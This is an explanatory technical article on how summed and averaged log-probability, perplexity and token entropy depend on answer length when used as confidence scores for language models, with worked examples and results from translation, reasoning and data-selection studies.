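# Length bias in entropy and perplexity as confidence measures for language models

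## Token probabilities, entropy and perplexity as measures of confidence

Large language models generate text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so these probabilities are available for every answer without extra computation. Researchers and engineers use them to estimate how confident a model is in its answer, mostly through the answer's log-probability, its perplexity, or the entropy of the model's predictions at each token. These scores vary with the length of the answer. One answer can look more confident than another only because it is shorter or longer, and a system that relies on the score may then favour short or long answers regardless of quality. Length bias usually means a dependence of a confidence score on answer length that does not reflect a difference in answer quality.

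### How a model assigns probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages often break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In this field, length nearly always means the number of tokens.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates are "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" as the next token is 0.77. The loop continues until the model produces an end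 marker or the text reaches a length limit. Each probability is conditional on all the preceding text, including the model's own output, so one odd word changes every distribution after it.

Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the n tokens of an answer y. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

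Scores from different papers can be hard to compare because they may be computed from different distributions. Programs often sharpen the model's distribution before sampling from it (a "temperature" below 1 does this) or cut off its unlikely end. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, sample at a temperature of 0.7 but compute their scores from the model's original distribution, at temperature 1 with nothing cut off. A perplexity computed from the sharpened distribution would usually be lower for the same text.

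### Scores that use only the produced tokens

The basic quantity is the token log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it actually produced:

ℓₜ = ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token's log-probability is never above zero. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and −0.69 for a token with probability 0.5. Three scores for a whole answer can be calculated from the log-probabilities of its tokens.

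Summed log-probability: S = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ = ln P(y | x)

Mean log-probability: M = S / n

Perplexity: PPL = exp(−M)

The sum is the logarithm of the product above, so it measures how likely the model was to produce exactly this text. The mean is this sum divided by the number of tokens. Perplexity converts the mean to a scale where 1 is complete certainty and higher values mean less confidence. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing, on average, between two equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues use the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity falls whenever the mean rises, so the two always rank answers identically, and *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) treats them as equivalent for picking the most confident answer. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li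 and colleagues, 2024) traces perplexity to work by Jelinek and others in 1977, long before large language models.

In a hypothetical example, answer A has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Answer B has ten tokens, one with probability 0.5 and nine with probability 0.9.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 3 | 10 | |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.36 | 0.19 | A |
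| Summed log-probability | −1.02 | −1.64 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.34 | −0.16 | B |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.85 | B |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.18 | B |

The log probabilities for answer A sum to −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, an average of −0.34 over its three tokens. For B, they sum to −0.69 + 9 × (−0.105) = −1.64, an average of −0.16 over ten tokens. Each answer has one uncertain token, which contributes −0.69. The model was nearly twice as likely to produce A as B, but B's tokens were more probable on average. Neither comparison establishes which answer is more likely to be correct.

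The names of these scores vary, and some are misleading. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty measures, uses "maximum sequence probability" for 1 − P(y | x), which ranks answers in the reverse order of the sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, call the mean log-probability "trajectory-level entropy" and note that they added the division by length to an earlier formula. *PRISM* (2026) uses their version but describes trajectory entropy in words as the total log-probability of the response. Neither quantity is the entropy of a distribution. Readers who meet the term need to check whether the formula divides by n, because that division reverses the ranking in the example above.

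### Scores that use the whole distribution

A produced-token score throws away everything the model predicted except the probability of one token per position. Token entropy keeps the rest. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and pₜ(v) is the probability of v at that position. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. For the four candidates after "So long and thanks for" it is 1.21 nats, not far below the 1.39 of four equal candidates. Mean token entropy is the average over the positions of an answer:

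mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that perplexity depends on the path the sampling took, since it is computed only from the probabilities of the tokens drawn. After "So long and thanks for", the token log-probability is −0.82 if the model draws "all" and −2.53 if it draws "that". The entropy at that position is 1.21 either way, because it is the average of −ℓₜ over all possible draws. The draw still affects the entropy at later positions, because the drawn token becomes part of the model's input.

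The same token probability can also occur with different entropies. If the 0.5 token in answer A had a single alternative, also at 0.5, the entropy at that position would be 0.69 nats. With fifty alternatives at 0.01 each, it would be 2.65 nats, but every score in the table would stay the same. The listed probabilities are therefore not enough to calculate the mean token entropy of A or B.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses mean token entropy and two simpler measures, one based on the probability of the most likely token and the other on the gap between the top two. Self-certainty, a related measure introduced by Kang and colleagues, averages how far each distribution lies from a uniform one. The phrase "length-normalised entropy" has more than one meaning. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* it means mean token entropy.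 Huang and colleagues describe an entropy over whole answers, with a length-normalised variant that takes the mean log-probability of each possible answer and averages over the answers. In practice this requires several samples, and the result is a property of the question rather than of any one answer.

All these scores measure how predictable the wording was to the model, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true. A model can be confident in its wording and still get the fact wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a version of this. If a model predicts a long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong. The scores are useful to the extent that confident wording and correct answers occur together.

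### What people use the scores for

One use is deciding when to abstain. The system answers if the score is good enough and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Researchers usually test uncertainty scores this way too, and call it selective prediction. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, list fourteen evaluations, eleven of which use question answering. Even with a sensible threshold, the choice of score affects which answers are released. Withholding answers with a perplexity above 1.3 would withhold answer A and release B, while withholding those with a total probability below 0.3 would release A and withhold B.

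Confidence scores are also used to choose among sampled answers. Best-of-N selection samples N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. A related method counts every answer as a vote, weighted by its confidence. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested this method on nine models and four sets of reasoning problems in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. When votes were weighted by the geometric mean of token probabilities, ten samples did as well as 14.6 samples under a plain majority vote.

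Scores can also rank fixed options that the model did not generate. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify the sentiment of a sentence by asking for it in a prompt and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Length doesn't affect the comparison when each option is a single token, but it does when one option is a phrase and another is a full sentence.

Developers also use these scores to filter training data, for instance by discarding documents whose perplexity under a reference model is too high. Since 2025, researchers have also used them as training rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mean log-probability, mean token entropy and self-certainty instead of checking answers against correct ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes Intuitor, a method whose only reward is mean self-certainty. Length bias is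 more serious when the scores are rewards, because training can change the length of the model's answers.

These uses involve two kinds of comparison. Abstention compares answers to different questions, and data filtering compares unrelated documents. Best-of-N selection, weighted voting and option ranking compare candidate answers to the same question. So does reward training under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Zhang and colleagues used, which rewards each sampled answer relative to the other answers to the same question.

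A confidence score can work well for comparing answers to different questions but fail for comparing answers to the same question. In a thought experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its values match the actual rates of success, but it cannot help pick the best of several answers to one question because they all get the same number.

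One study compared four confidence methods using pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. It counted how often the right answer had the higher confidence, where chance is 50%. Asking the model for a yes-or-no statement of confidence gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005, but favored the right answer in only 52.2% of pairs. The geometric mean of token probabilities had the highest calibration error, 0.090, but favored the right answer in 59.0%.

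The distinction matters because answer length varies for different reasons in the two cases. Across questions, much of the variation comes from the questions themselves, because some need a long derivation and others only a name. Among answers to the same question, length varies only with the approach and wording of each sample. A length effect measured across questions therefore may not hold within a single question.

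### When length carries real information

Length is sometimes a sign of quality, so showing that a score is biased requires checking whether quality changes with length too. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, did this for translation, grade-school arithmetic problems and one-sentence news summaries. In translation, quality was nearly flat as outputs grew longer, but the confidence scores showed clear trends, with the sum and the mean moving in opposite directions, which is bias in the strict sense. In arithmetic, accuracy fell as answers grew longer, probably because harder problems need more steps and each step can introduce an error. In summarisation, quality rose slightly with length. A score that ignored length would therefore lose information in arithmetic and summarisation.

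Length can be strongly linked to error in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *U-Space* (2026) finds that on four benchmarks the median incorrect reasoning trace is 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the two distributions overlap substantially. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, used trace length as a confidence score. It did about as well as the confidence the models stated when asked. It also still worked after the researchers controlled for problem difficulty, so at least in those models, length does not only reflect how hard the problem is.

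Ielanskyi and colleagues compared uncertainty measures on question answering and included answer length as one of them. With correctness averaged over several language-model judges, answer length ranked in the top three about 31% of the time, compared with about 12% for perplexity. If the judges' verdicts themselves depend on length, that may explain some of this result.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this worry by marking answers with exact matching. Length alone still separated right from wrong answers well on open-ended mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965, but the range was only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more confident than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

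The two studies disagree about what produces the signal. Devic and colleagues attribute it to training for reasoning, since they found little signal in models without that training. Althoubi found no such difference on competition mathematics, where length scored an average of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and argues that the signal depends on whether the task allows answers to vary in length. That explanation fits both sets of results, because Devic and colleagues tested mainly on knowledge and multiple-choice questions. In all eight of Althoubi's models, the signal was also weaker on benchmarks other than the original mathematics set, by 0.079 to 0.220. The benchmark can therefore determine whether the relationship between length and confidence is mostly information or mostly bias.

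## Why summed scores favour short answers

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so adding a token to a text can never raise its summed log-probability. In practice the sum always falls, because the usual output layer of a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. If the tokens cost c nats each on average, an answer of n tokens has

S = −cn

and a probability of e^(−cn). When c is about the same for short and long answers, the sum falls in a straight line as answers get longer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, describe the same relationship in terms of probability, which shrinks exponentially with length.

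If the average log-probability per token is −0.2 nats, a typical token has a probability of 0.82. A 20-token answer then has a summed log-probability of −4 and a probability of about 2%. A 200-token answer has a summed log-probability of −40 and a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. The longer answer would score higher only if its average log-probability per token were above −0.02 nats, a typical probability above 0.98. Vashurin and colleagues found that uncertainty measured by summed scores rose with length in translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a recent general-purpose model.

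Summed token entropy depends on length in the same way. Entropy is never negative, so the total never falls as an answer gets longer, and an answer of n tokens with an average entropy of h nats per token has a total of hn nats. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) connects this total to the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers, which by the chain rule equals the average total over answers sampled from the model. A distribution over long texts can therefore have a higher entropy than one over short texts even if the model is equally certain at each token.

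### Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers met this problem decades before large language models. Brown and colleagues wrote in a 1990 paper on statistical translation that "short English strings are improperly favored over longer English strings", as quoted in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020).

The neural systems that later replaced statistical ones usually use beam search to look for a translation with a high summed log-probability. Beam search builds translations from left to right. At each step it extends every partial translation by every possible next token, then keeps only the k results with the highest sums, where k is the beam size. A beam size of 1 is greedy search. A wider beam generally finds translations with higher sums, so it should also find better translations if the sum measures quality.

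Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured translation quality at different beam sizes for eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality peaked and then fell as the beam widened. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam much further on a Russian–English system. When they increased it from 10 to 1,000, BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human reference translation, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The output shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations at the wider beam were empty. Adding a fixed bonus for each word raised BLEU to 25.7 at the same beam size, which is good evidence that length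 caused most of the damage.

Even a beam of 1,000 covers a tiny part of the possible translations. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the highest-scoring translation of each of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. Their program abandons a partial translation as soon as its sum drops below that of a complete translation already found. This is safe because further tokens can only lower the sum.

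| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was good largely because of these misses. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty. Three other systems, with different architectures or sizes, also gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

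Banning empty output did not remove the bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were just above that minimum. But the summed score worked well for comparing translations of the same length. When they fixed the length to that of the reference, on about half the sentences, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly better than the 37.0 of beam search.

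### The end-of-sequence token

Every token added to a text lowers its summed log-probability, so a text scores lower than its own beginning. This rule doesn't directly apply to finished answers, because each ends with an end-of-sequence token whose log-probability is part of the sum. "Paris" followed by the end token, for example, is not the beginning of "Paris is the capital of France". If the model gives a very low probability to stopping after "Paris", the end token can lower the sum more than all the words that would otherwise have followed. In principle, then, summed scores need not favour short answers if the model makes early stopping improbable enough.

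A summed score can favour an empty translation even when stopping immediately is unlikely. An empty translation consists of the end token alone, so its score is the log-probability of that one token, while any other translation's score is the sum over all its tokens. In an example from Murray and Chiang, the empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation, of about a dozen tokens, had already fallen below that by the third step. The empty translation ranked only 622nd among the possible first steps, so a narrow beam discarded it before the correct translation's score fell below its own, whereas a beam of 1,000 would keep it.

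Shi and colleagues found that a German–English system gave stopping immediately a log-probability of −8.94, about 1 in 7,600, while reference translations averaged −0.40 nats per token. At that rate, a 20-token translation scores −8.0, higher than the empty one, but a 23-token translation scores −9.2, which is lower. To keep the empty translation from scoring higher, the model would have to make immediate stopping exponentially less likely as the source sentence gets longer.

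Label smoothing made this bias worse. This common training technique sets the target probability of the correct token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. With it, the average negative log-probability per token rose to 0.51 nats, so a 20-token translation scored −10.2, below the empty translation at −9.41. On 200 test sentences with a beam of 512, the share of empty translations rose from 43.0% to 52.5%. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show mathematically that label smoothing acts as a hidden penalty on length. Undoing it at translation time raised BLEU by up to 0.3 with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200, where length matters more.

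Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, since 43.0% of the translations were empty without it. The training data contained no empty translations, so the probability of stopping immediately should have been close to zero. Shi and colleagues attribute the excess to using one end token for sentences of every length, which makes the token somewhat probable even in positions where it never occurred in training. When they retrained the system with a different end token for each length, the log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The output was still only 74% as long as the references, so the change eliminated most empty translations but not the general preference for short ones.

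### Whether the model or the search is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to searching for the single most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for six translation directions. The lengths of these samples matched human translations reasonably well, while beam search usually produced shorter text. The empty translation appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the sentences held out from training, depending on the direction. For those sentences, it appeared only about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples.

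An output this rare can still be the most probable one, because the remaining probability is spread over so many alternatives. On the held-out sentences, the 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, and for some sentences all 1,000 were different.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that even a perfectly trained model can assign its highest probability to a bad output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the bad outputs are the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third. A model that learned the abstract frequencies exactly would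 almost never produce a bad output when sampled, but an exact search for its most probable output would always return one.

Their measurements fit this explanation. In a Chinese–English system, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, yet the empty translation was more often the most probable output. Its probability fell too slowly to offset the growing number of valid translations. But the end-token experiment shows that the models also had faults, since a change in training removed most of the empty outputs.

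Yoshida and colleagues found the same behaviour in large language models from 2023. In LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two variants of the model that were trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not empty were factual questions with a single answer.

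Current chatbots mostly sample their text, so they seldom run into this. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that wider beams still do not improve results on difficult mathematics and science questions, though length need not be the reason. The bias matters whenever a program ranks finished texts by summed log-probability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, study recommendation systems in which a language model generates the title of the next product a customer may want, choosing only from titles in the catalogue. They divided products into five groups by title length, each with the same share of the correct recommendations in the test data. Ranking by summed log-probability strongly favoured products with short titles. The same arithmetic affects comparisons between multiple-choice options of unequal length and training that rewards a high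 summed log-probability.

### The probability of a wording and of a meaning

The summed score measures exactly how likely the model was to produce this text. It is a mistake to treat that likelihood as the probability that the answer is right.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, no wording has a probability above 0.5, but the probability that the answer means Paris is 0.9. In general, the probability of a meaning m is the sum over all the wordings that express it:

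P(m | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every wording y that means m

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe the same division of probability between single words such as "computer" and "PC". The summed log-probability of an answer y with meaning m therefore splits into two parts:

ln P(y | x) = ln P(m | x) + ln P(y | m, x)

The first part measures how likely the model is to give an answer with this meaning, and the second measures how likely it is to choose this wording for it. The second part is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

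Longer answers usually offer more choices of wording. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, point out that when n next words are equally plausible, each can have a probability of at most 1/n. If a correct answer has ten places where either of two words would do equally well, it has 1,024 possible wordings. If the model gives the correct meaning a total probability of 0.9, each wording has a probability of about 0.0009 and a summed log-probability of −7.04. Of this, −0.11 comes from doubt about the meaning and −6.93 from the choice of words. A wrong one-word answer with the remaining probability of 0.1 scores −2.30. The sum therefore ranks the wrong answer above every wording of the right one, although the model is nine times as likely to give the right answer.

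Part of the penalty on long answers is justified. "Paris, which has about two million inhabitants" makes an extra claim, and if the model is uncertain about the population, the answer should score lower than "Paris" alone. The first part of the formula covers this uncertainty, but neither the sum nor a correction based only on token count can separate it from the penalty for wording.

*MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts text generation with image classification. If a well-calibrated classifier gives the label "cat" a probability of 75%, there is a 75% chance that the picture shows a cat, because each label stands for one meaning. Text has no such one-to-one relationship with meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore defines the probability of a complete phrase separately from that of a group of phrases with the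 same meaning, and reserves some probability for text that fits none of the listed meanings. Even the probability of a meaning matches the chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, nevertheless defend the summed log-probability as a measure of uncertainty, if it comes from the model's most probable answer, y*. They start from a scoring rule that gives 0 when an output is the most probable one and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − P(y* | x), the chance that an answer sampled from the model would differ from y*. Finding y* takes too much computation, so they use the answer from greedy search, and report that its summed log-probability matches or outperforms methods that need many samples. They regard dividing by length as a heuristic that makes the estimate worse.

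Their derivation treats every wording as a separate outcome, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as a disagreement. It justifies the sum as a measure of how concentrated the model's probability is on one text, but it doesn't remove the effect of paraphrases. The sum can still do well in tests because of how answers are marked. Reference answers in the trivia dataset TriviaQA are typically short, and Kuhn and colleagues note that longer answers may well be more uncertain when the aim is to match such a reference exactly. The sum's bias towards short answers then helps to predict which answers will be marked correct.

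## Why averaged scores usually favour long answers

Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty on length. If every token had the same log-probability, a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer would have the same mean. But some tokens are much easier to predict than others, so the mean still depends on what the extra tokens are. If an answer of n tokens has mean log-probability Mₙ and the model adds a token with log-probability ℓₙ₊₁, the new mean is

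Mₙ₊₁ = Mₙ + (ℓₙ₊₁ − Mₙ) / (n + 1)

Adding a token always lowers an answer's total log-probability, but it raises the mean, and so lowers the perplexity, whenever the token is more predictable than the average so far. Similarly, a position where the model is nearly certain lowers the mean token entropy. Long answers usually get better averages because most of their extra tokens are easy to predict.

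### Later tokens have more context

In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. As Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) recount in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, their uncertainty fell as they saw more text, up to about 100 letters. Shannon estimated that the uncertainty would eventually level off between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter (a bit is 0.69 nats).

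Information theory predicts the fall. Under the true distribution of a language, seeing more of the preceding text cannot raise the average uncertainty about the next symbol, although a surprising sentence can still leave a reader less sure of what comes next.

Language models can use far more context than Shannon's volunteers did. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the average negative log-probability of a token fell as a power of its position in a 1,024-token text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that the decline often continues to at least 10,000 characters, and that a growing share of characters becomes nearly certain.

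To separate the effect of context from that of content, Lufkin and colleagues scored the same 32-token passages from books and scientific documents repeatedly, each time giving the model more of the preceding text. For all four models, from the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the average loss fell at every step over a roughly 4,000-fold range of context. According to their fitted exponents, each doubling of the context reduced the loss by about 77% to 83% as much as the previous doubling. It made little difference whether a passage came a quarter or three quarters of the way through a document, so the amount of visible text seems to matter more than position.

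This suggests that the effect of added context should be strongest when the prompt is short. A 350-token answer expands the context eightfold by its last token if it follows a 50-token question, but barely changes it after a 10,000-token prompt. The effect is also small, as Lufkin and colleagues note that surprisal differed between passages by many times the amount that context changed it for any one passage.

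These measurements used existing text, but text that a model generates itself shows a similar decline. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tracked the exponential of mean token entropy, which they call the branching factor and interpret as the number of plausible next tokens. In answers from Llama models, the branching factor usually fell smoothly as the answer got longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the decline does not require the model to learn about a subject.

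To test why the branching factor falls as an output gets longer, researchers replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement, then fell again as the model conditioned on more of its own text. Unexpected information in the middle of a task also raised it. The branching factor therefore tends to fall over a long answer, but it may not if new information keeps arriving.

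Perplexity and mean token entropy both tend to favour long answers. Yang and colleagues prove that in long texts sampled from a model, the average negative log-probability of the tokens converges to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. Switching between the two scores therefore does little to remove the bias for long answers.

The branching factor depended on more than length. Training to follow instructions lowered it by a factor of 2 to 5. When Yang and colleagues compared models at equal lengths on multiple-choice questions, those that write out long reasoning had a lower branching factor than those that answer directly, even near the start of the output.

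A model with more context predicts better, so some of the added confidence is justified. But Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* that some of it is not. They ran three long-context models on six books and increased the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. For one model, Yi-6B-200K, the average loss per token fell from 2.105 to 2.015. They call this figure perplexity, but their formula leaves out the exponential. When the context first doubled, the loss fell for 52.6% of tokens and rose for 43.7%.

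Entropy fell with longer context both where the model's top prediction was right and where it was wrong. The model became more certain even at the positions where it was wrong, which is a problem for anyone using entropy to detect errors.

### A few uncertain tokens in a long answer

Averages would depend on length even if context had no effect, because a model's uncertainty is concentrated in a small share of its tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while reasoning about competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%.

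The uncertain positions tended to be where the reasoning could change direction, with words such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The nearly certain ones mostly completed something already started, such as a word, code or a formula.

A simple model shows what this does to an average. Suppose an answer of n tokens contains k hard tokens that cost c nats each, and the remaining tokens cost e nats each. The mean cost is

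[kc + (n − k)e] / n = e + k(c − e) / n

As n grows with k fixed, the second term shrinks towards zero and the mean approaches e, the cost of an easy token. With k = 10, c = 1.5 and e = 0.1:

| Tokens in the answer | Summed cost | Mean cost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| 200 | 34 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 64 | 0.128 | 1.14 |

All four answers contain the same ten uncertain tokens, and the longer ones are no less uncertain about them. But a system that withholds answers with a perplexity above 1.3 would withhold only the shortest, which has 50 tokens. The summed negative log-probability instead rises with length, from 19 to 64 nats.

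This argument assumes that k, the number of hard tokens, stays fixed as the answer gets longer. If hard tokens instead make up a constant fraction f of the answer, the mean is e + f(c − e) at any length, so a 500-token answer with 100 hard tokens has a mean of 0.38, the same as the 50-token answer. Dilution therefore depends on what the extra text contains. Restating the question or spelling out routine arithmetic adds many tokens but few hard ones. A harder problem can raise the proportion of hard tokens as the answer grows, and then the mean gets worse with length.

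Dilution can also hide differences between answers to one question. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 512 responses by Qwen3-14B to each problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. Mean token entropy did not separate good responses from bad ones, but the summed entropy of only the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens did. They therefore selected the training examples with the highest sums.

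Their sum grows with length because 0.5% of a longer response is more tokens. Training on the 20% of examples with the highest sums gave an average mathematics score of 31.3, against 23.9 for a random 20%. But training on the longest 20% gave 29.1, about two thirds of the gain.

### Step length and the choice of training data

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how dilution can distort the choice of training data. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions that larger models wrote. When a problem has many solutions, one common method keeps those with the highest mean log-probability under the small model, on the theory that the small model learns best from text it already predicts well.

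The researchers collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four large models. They sampled until they had correct solutions, except on a few very hard problems, so correctness can explain little about which solutions the method selected. Qwen3-4B-Base scored all 16,000 solutions, and each selection method kept the best five per problem.

One comparison covered three selection methods: the highest mean log-probability (equivalently, the lowest perplexity), the lowest mean token entropy, and a local score that averages within each reasoning step and then across steps. Every method favoured solutions with longer steps, where a step is roughly a sentence. Splitting the text at blank lines or with a standard language-processing tool gave similar results. The local score is still biased because the average within a step depends on the step's length.

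#### The first token of each step

The mean log-probability of a step rose steadily with its length. Wang, Miao and colleagues attribute this to the first token, which often determines the direction of the reasoning and so tends to be hard to predict. In one of their examples, an eight-token step beginning "But again" has a mean of −2.15, and its first token has a log-probability of −6.69. A 67-token step with the same opening has a mean of −0.41, even though its first token has a log-probability of −5.48.

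For a solution with L steps and n tokens, the arithmetic is the same as in the k/n model:

M = (L/n) × F + (1 − L/n) × R

where F is the mean log-probability of the first tokens and R is that of all the others. Longer steps reduce L/n, the share of first tokens, and the mean moves towards R.

Removing the first token from both steps closes only about a third of the gap between them. The eight-token step still has a mean of −1.51, compared with about −0.33 for the 67-token step, because the second and third tokens of the short step were also hard to predict. Uncertainty seems to be spread over the opening words of a step.

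#### Longer steps but shorter solutions

The selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400, so selection by averaged scores favoured shorter solutions. This apparent exception to the usual bias comes from mixing four sources.

Among solutions from any one source, longer ones had higher mean log-probabilities. The researchers also divided token positions into 20 ranges and found that the average log-probability rose from beginning to end for all four sources. Some of this rise may come from a change in the sample, since only long solutions reach the last ranges.

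The differences between sources were larger than these trends. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote longer steps than the other models, and its solutions at every length had higher mean log-probabilities than any other model's solutions at any length. The selection methods therefore selected too many of its solutions. If those solutions were also shorter overall, that would explain the preference for shorter text. The four models differ in more than step length, though, so Qwen3-4B-Base may predict one model's wording better for other reasons.

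#### Two corrections and their results

The simpler of the two corrections, ASLEC-DROP, leaves the first token of every step out of the average and so uses only R. The other, ASLEC-CASL, keeps the first tokens but removes the estimated effect of how many there are. It fits a linear regression of M on F, R and the share L/n, then subtracts the part due to the share:

corrected score = M − γ × (L/n)

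Across all the solutions, γ was −0.680, so raising the share of first tokens by 0.05 lowers the mean by 0.034 nats, which is equivalent to making every token 3.3% less probable. For solutions by gpt-oss-120b, γ was −1.284, and the same change is equivalent to making every token 6.2% less probable.

The researchers then trained models on the selected solutions. These are results for Qwen3-4B-Base on a competition test (AIME 2025) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500):

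| How the solutions were chosen | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest local score | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Shortest | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| At random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest | 26.7% | 77.8% |
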